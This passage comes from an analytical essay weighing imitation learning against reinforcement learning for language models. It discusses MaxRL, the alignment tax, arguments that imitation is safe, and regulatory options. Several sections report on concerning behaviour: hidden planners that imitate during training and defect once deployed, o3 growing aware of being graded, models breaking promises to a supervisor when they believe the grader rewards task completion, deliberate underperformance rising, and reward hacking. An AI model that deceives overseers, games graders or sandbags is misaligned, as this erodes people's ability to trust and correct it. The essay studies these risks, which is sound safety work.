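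Results from the other hybrids are mixed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gained nothing from RL on long proofs, where the reward depended on matching a whole reference text. That fits the explanation. But EBFT beat supervised fine-tuning on raw GitHub code, even though its reward also came from comparison with human text and involved no simple rule for correctness. Training on the model's own attempts may therefore be useful in itself, perhaps because it exposes the errors that accumulate when a model continues its own text. The explanation is most convincing for mathematics and code, where a program checks the output and the model doesn't have to learn the rule.

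### Maximising the log of the success rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approaches the middle ground from the side of reward. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem. Ordinary RL maximises the average of $p$ over all problems, while maximum likelihood RL, or MaxRL, aims at the average of $\log p$. The gradients differ by a single factor:

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

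If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, $1/p$ is 100, so the problem has 100 times as much influence on training as it has in ordinary RL. Raising $p$ from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.01 to the expected reward, the same as raising it from 98 to 99 per cent. But the first improvement adds 0.69 to $\log p$, while the second adds 0.01.

We can't calculate $p$, but we can estimate the gradient from the model's attempts. Ordinary RL adds up the updates from the successes and divides by the number of attempts, whereas MaxRL divides by the number of successes. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, that success gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. MaxRL is the one-solution-per-problem version of filtered fine-tuning, with new attempts at every step. Davis and Recht made a similar observation earlier.

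When no attempt succeeds there is nothing to learn from, so the full factor of 100 requires unlimited sampling. With $N$ attempts per problem, the average weight is

$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

The numerator is pass@$N$. The table compares this weight with those of other methods. GRPO's weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Success rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | MaxRL, 128 attempts | Exact log objective |
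|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 72 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 16 attempts per problem, MaxRL does not give the hardest problems much more weight than GRPO does. The two methods differ more on the easiest problems, because GRPO gives a problem the model almost always solves as much weight as one it almost never solves.

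The weighting had large effects in experiments. When a small model learned to navigate mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat a standard policy-gradient method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On image recognition, where developers can also train on log loss directly, MaxRL came close to matching that training when given enough attempts, while ordinary RL made little progress.

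The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL did about as well as GRPO or better on a single try. With many tries, it beat the base model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO often fell below it. With a perfect checker, the MaxRL model needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same success rate. This suggests that some of the loss of variety Yue and colleagues found comes from how RL methods weight problems rather than from training on reward itself.

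MaxRL maximises the probability of passing a correctness check, rather than the probability of what a person wrote, so it has a task objective despite its name. A correct proof gets the same credit whether it uses "so" or "hence", and a correct method that no human has tried gets as much credit as the standard one. MaxRL doesn't need demonstrations during this stage, but it does need the check and a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

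Like log loss, MaxRL heavily penalises giving the right outcome almost no chance. Suppose a model can either solve one problem 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, or solve both 40 per cent of the time. The first option scores higher under ordinary RL, with an average success rate of 50 per cent against 40. The second scores higher under the log objective, because its average log success rate is −0.92, compared with −2.31. The second option makes sense for a user who can check several attempts, but ordinary RL would be better for a user who asks only once. The log objective also makes mistakes in the answer key more harmful. If a problem's listed answer is wrong, a capable model will rarely give that answer, but when it does, MaxRL will reinforce the error far more strongly than ordinary RL would.

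## What safety gains or loses by the answer

Training on reward teaches a model to produce whatever is rewarded, including wrong answers if the answer key is faulty. In mathematics, the result is a few wrong answers. A fault in the reward for an agent that handles money or runs computers could do far more harm, so some researchers would prefer that developers train models to copy people. How many developers would agree depends on how much performance they would lose.

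### The price of the safer target

To see the alignment tax in practice, suppose an imitator completes 80 per cent of the jobs a customer gives it, a task-trained model completes 95 per cent, and a person needs an hour to fix each failure. On 1,000 jobs, the imitator leaves 200 hours of repairs and the task-trained model leaves 50. If an hour costs \$60, the customer should be willing to pay up to \$9,000 more for the task-trained model. The imitator's developer could close some of the gap by having it try each job ten times and checking the results, but would then pay for ten times as much computing.

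If ten laboratories could build the most capable models, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting the tax, the chance that all ten accepted would be 60 per cent. If each had an 80 per cent chance, it would be 11 per cent. One refusal matters little if the harm falls on that laboratory's own customers, but a great deal if the danger is an AI that nobody can control.

The performance that developers give up by choosing imitation over task training also varies by task. Where nobody can score the results, they can't use task training anyway, so they give up nothing. They probably give up the most on long tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software.

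### What no person would do

Christiano thought imitation safer because a model that copies people won't deliberately do what they wouldn't. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same idea to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then let everyone die. A model that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person, and training pushes models towards good imitations. They conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction needs an unusually rigorous argument, and they reply to six existing arguments that it would.

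This leaves room for lesser harms, because people commit fraud and sabotage. If one person in 10,000 would steal from a customer in a given situation, a perfect imitator that faced it a million times a day would steal about 100 times a day. A developer would at least have some idea of what to look for, since the thefts would resemble those that people commit.

Real imitators are imperfect, and log loss barely penalises rare departures from human behaviour, such as the stray tokens that made GPT-2's sampled text incoherent. Random errors of this kind would rarely be catastrophic, because taking control of the world would require a great many well-chosen steps in a row, and an imitator's errors would form such a sequence only if something organised them.

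### Imitating people who plan

People plan, so a model that learns to copy their decisions will probably learn something like their planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that the model is unlikely to learn exactly the right process, and that a slightly wrong one could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

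A model trained to imitate a shop manager who tries to raise this year's profits might learn the goal of raising profits but not the one-year limit. It may make almost the same decisions about stock and staff, so log loss would hardly distinguish it from a correct copy. Over a longer period, though, acquiring money and influence first could be the better strategy, since they help with nearly any goal. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered. He noted that the mistakes might be harmless, and that developers could use only kinds of model that don't learn to plan.

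Cohen and Hutter restate the worry that a model may learn "achieve this as well as possible" instead of "achieve this as a person would", because the first is often a simpler idea. They reply that the data contains overwhelming evidence against the first idea. For example, people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper still don't take over the world to make sure it turns out well. They also argue that a model clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, and that it would be odd for a model to treat people as ordinary humans in most situations and as perfect planners in a few. If a small correction would make the model fit the data better, they expect an advanced learning algorithm to find it.

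This is a strong reply to the idea of an unlimited planner, which would behave differently from people all the time. It is weaker against the shop manager's missing time limit, because training can correct that error only if the data includes decisions where the limit makes a difference. Records of ordinary life include many such decisions, such as retiring early or turning down a promotion. But there are few records of people with anything like the power an advanced AI might have.

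Another of the six arguments is that a model able to predict human planning must be able to plan, and might use that ability for its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. It then produces a plan, but nothing carries the plan out. Similarly, a chess player can work out an opponent's best move without playing it for them.

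In a more elaborate version, a hidden planner imitates people during training, so that training leaves it alone, and pursues its own goal once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a planner would contribute nothing to the imitation except its approval. They argue that giving approval requires no planning, so training should gradually replace the planner with something that always approves. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

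### Predicting an AI instead of a person

A predictor asked for superhuman work will probably predict the work of an AI, and as AI improves, this starts to happen with less ambitious requests. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would most likely have been outstanding humans in 1990 but almost certainly programs by 2022. In another example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ended an essay about the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. OpenAI had tuned that model after pretraining, which may have encouraged the statement.

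A model might predict the output of an AI system that is trying to deceive its readers. That prediction could be dangerous even if the predicting model is not especially capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to say what a hostile superintelligence would say, and nobody should take that researcher's advice.

Cohen and Hutter consider a model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. They argue that the model would be imitating the story's human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world and could describe it only in outline. This is convincing for fiction, but Hubinger and colleagues are worried about text that real AI systems write. Cohen and Hutter assume that people produced the data, which is no longer true of the web, so their safety argument doesn't cover every model trained on likelihood.

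Hubinger and colleagues suggest several ways to keep a model predicting human writing rather than AI writing. A developer could remove AI-written text from the training data, or label every document with its date and source and then ask only for text written before powerful AI existed. The prompt could also describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips.

These methods stop working when people are too unlikely to have produced the requested work. Suppose the model assigns a 1 per cent probability to a deceptive AI already existing and being able to fake whatever the prompt describes. If people had only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the work, the model would assign about ten times as much probability to the AI being the author. As a last resort, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for less ambitious work.

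### Whether RL dilutes human behaviour

According to the July 2026 argument that models owe most of their abilities to imitation, models also get their human-like behaviour, both good and bad, from human text. On this view, RL reinforces whatever scores well, which favours ruthless behaviour unless developers take special precautions. As developers add more RL, it dilutes the human-like behaviour. This would explain why current models mostly behave decently but sometimes chase a score in ways that few people would. That is only partly reassuring, because if a comparatively small amount of RL already causes visible problems, a larger amount could cause much worse ones, and nobody knows how quickly the dilution happens.

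Critics replied that the amount a model learns from each kind of training is weak evidence of where its goals come from. A model needs a lot of information to know what thousands of bakeries are famous for, and none of it matters for safety. Goals and general habits of reasoning may take very little information, since even a complete program for RL training fits into about 500 lines of code. Morris and colleagues' experiment, in which 26 bytes of changes greatly improved a model's maths, makes this objection more plausible, although they did not test whether such a small change could alter a model's goals.

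Pretraining also teaches tendencies that look like goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat, and a model with tools could act on such a prediction. Some of a model's goal-like tendencies can therefore come from human text, even if RL disproportionately shapes the rest.

However, human text also includes villains, fanatics and invented aliens, so a model can stay close to it without resembling a decent person. RL might exaggerate some of these patterns. The resulting character could be basically human with some ruthless instincts or basically ruthless with some human habits, and it might be hard to tell which in everyday use.

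Models' written reasoning remains mostly readable, which those who believe that imitation still dominates also cite as evidence. They argue that if RL had transformed the models, the reasoning should have drifted much further from ordinary language. But familiar words can take on new meanings. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during RL, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it, and that they needed extensive manual review to notice this.

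### Reward-seeking during training

The same study examined a stretch of o3's RL training that came before any safety training and targeted only capabilities. The share of responses on alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no alignment tests. More general reasoning about grading and oversight also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the whole increase, because the increase also occurred on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

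A model can think about a grader without misbehaving. In one test, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The researchers found no sign of a villainous persona, and successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare. Later training had mixed effects. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down. On a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

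A more direct measurement changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other's, the reverse. Fine-tuning was better than putting these claims in the prompt, where the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

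Each copy then faced a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job by using it. The table shows how often copies made early and late in o3's RL training broke the promise.

| Stage of RL | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

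The late model broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. RL had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would earn reward, rather than simply making it less honest. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it expects no one to check. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second honesty test.

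They also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and made the grader's preferences conflict with those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and with invented EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's choices grew during RL. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, which suggests that better absorption of the documents doesn't fully explain the growth. But the growth was clear on only two of the four tests the researchers examined most closely.

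With the method, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 15 and 2.

None of these comparisons includes a model trained only to imitate human text. The early copy of o3 had already had some RL, so the table shows the effect of more RL but not how a model would behave after imitation alone. Such a model might also respond to a grader, since many people write what they think an examiner wants. Running the same test on a model before any RL would show how much of the tendency comes from human text.

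Evidence on how easily RL leads to reward hacking is also mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models with RL in four games with deliberate loopholes and found that they often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of RL in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. How readily a model learns to hack probably depends on how often it finds a loophole by chance.

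### What each answer would mean in practice

If imitation could match task training at a similar cost, a cautious developer could leave out RL, and a regulator could restrict it without anyone losing much. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term, so that heavy rules for safer systems don't delay limits on the dangerous ones. But a rule that exempted every model trained by log loss would be easy to evade. The SWE-HERO coding model learned only by log loss, but from recordings of a model trained with RL, so a regulator would have to ask who or what had produced the demonstrations.

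Perhaps imitation can compete only with heavy elicitation, such as generating many attempts and keeping the one that scores best. Selecting by score brings back some of the danger of reward, because the best-scoring attempt may be one that fools the checker. The danger has a limit, however. If the imitator produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, then choosing the best of $N$ attempts produces it with probability at most

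$$N\,\pi_0(y)$$

since the response has to appear among the attempts before anyone can choose it. If the imitator would do something terrible once in a billion attempts, picking the best of 1,000 raises that to at most one in a million.

RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar limit. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of $\beta$, the ideal solution makes no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model, or about 22,000 times at $\beta=0.1$. A developer loses this protection by regularly replacing the reference model with a newer one, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Both limits are also useful only if the imitator is very unlikely to do harm, which a low log loss doesn't guarantee.

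If imitation falls well short of RL even with elicitation, a developer who refuses to use RL may mainly lose customers to less cautious rivals. Developers would then need rules that bind all of them, or ways to make RL safer. A regulator who banned RL would also deny people better tools, and so would need evidence of serious danger to justify the ban. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because developers could profit by breaking it.

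In the middle case, imitation is good enough up to some level of ability, perhaps "max human". Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform society will fall below that level. Developers could then use imitators to work out how to make stronger systems safe before anyone builds them. If a rival's task-trained models pass that level six months later, developers have only those six months to do this work.

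A developer in this position needs to know when to stop making prompts more ambitious. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a series of increasingly ambitious prompts, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when quality no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, but doesn't produce better work.

A regulator could restrict RL by task. For example, it could allow RL for proofs and programs that a computer can check, but require imitation for agents that manage people or money over months. However, RL on one kind of task can change how a model behaves on others. OpenAI used RL to improve o3's ability, and this also changed how o3 behaved on tests of honesty. If a model had been trained with RL on code, the regulator would need to compare its behaviour on other work with that of a pre-RL copy before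 approving it for that work.
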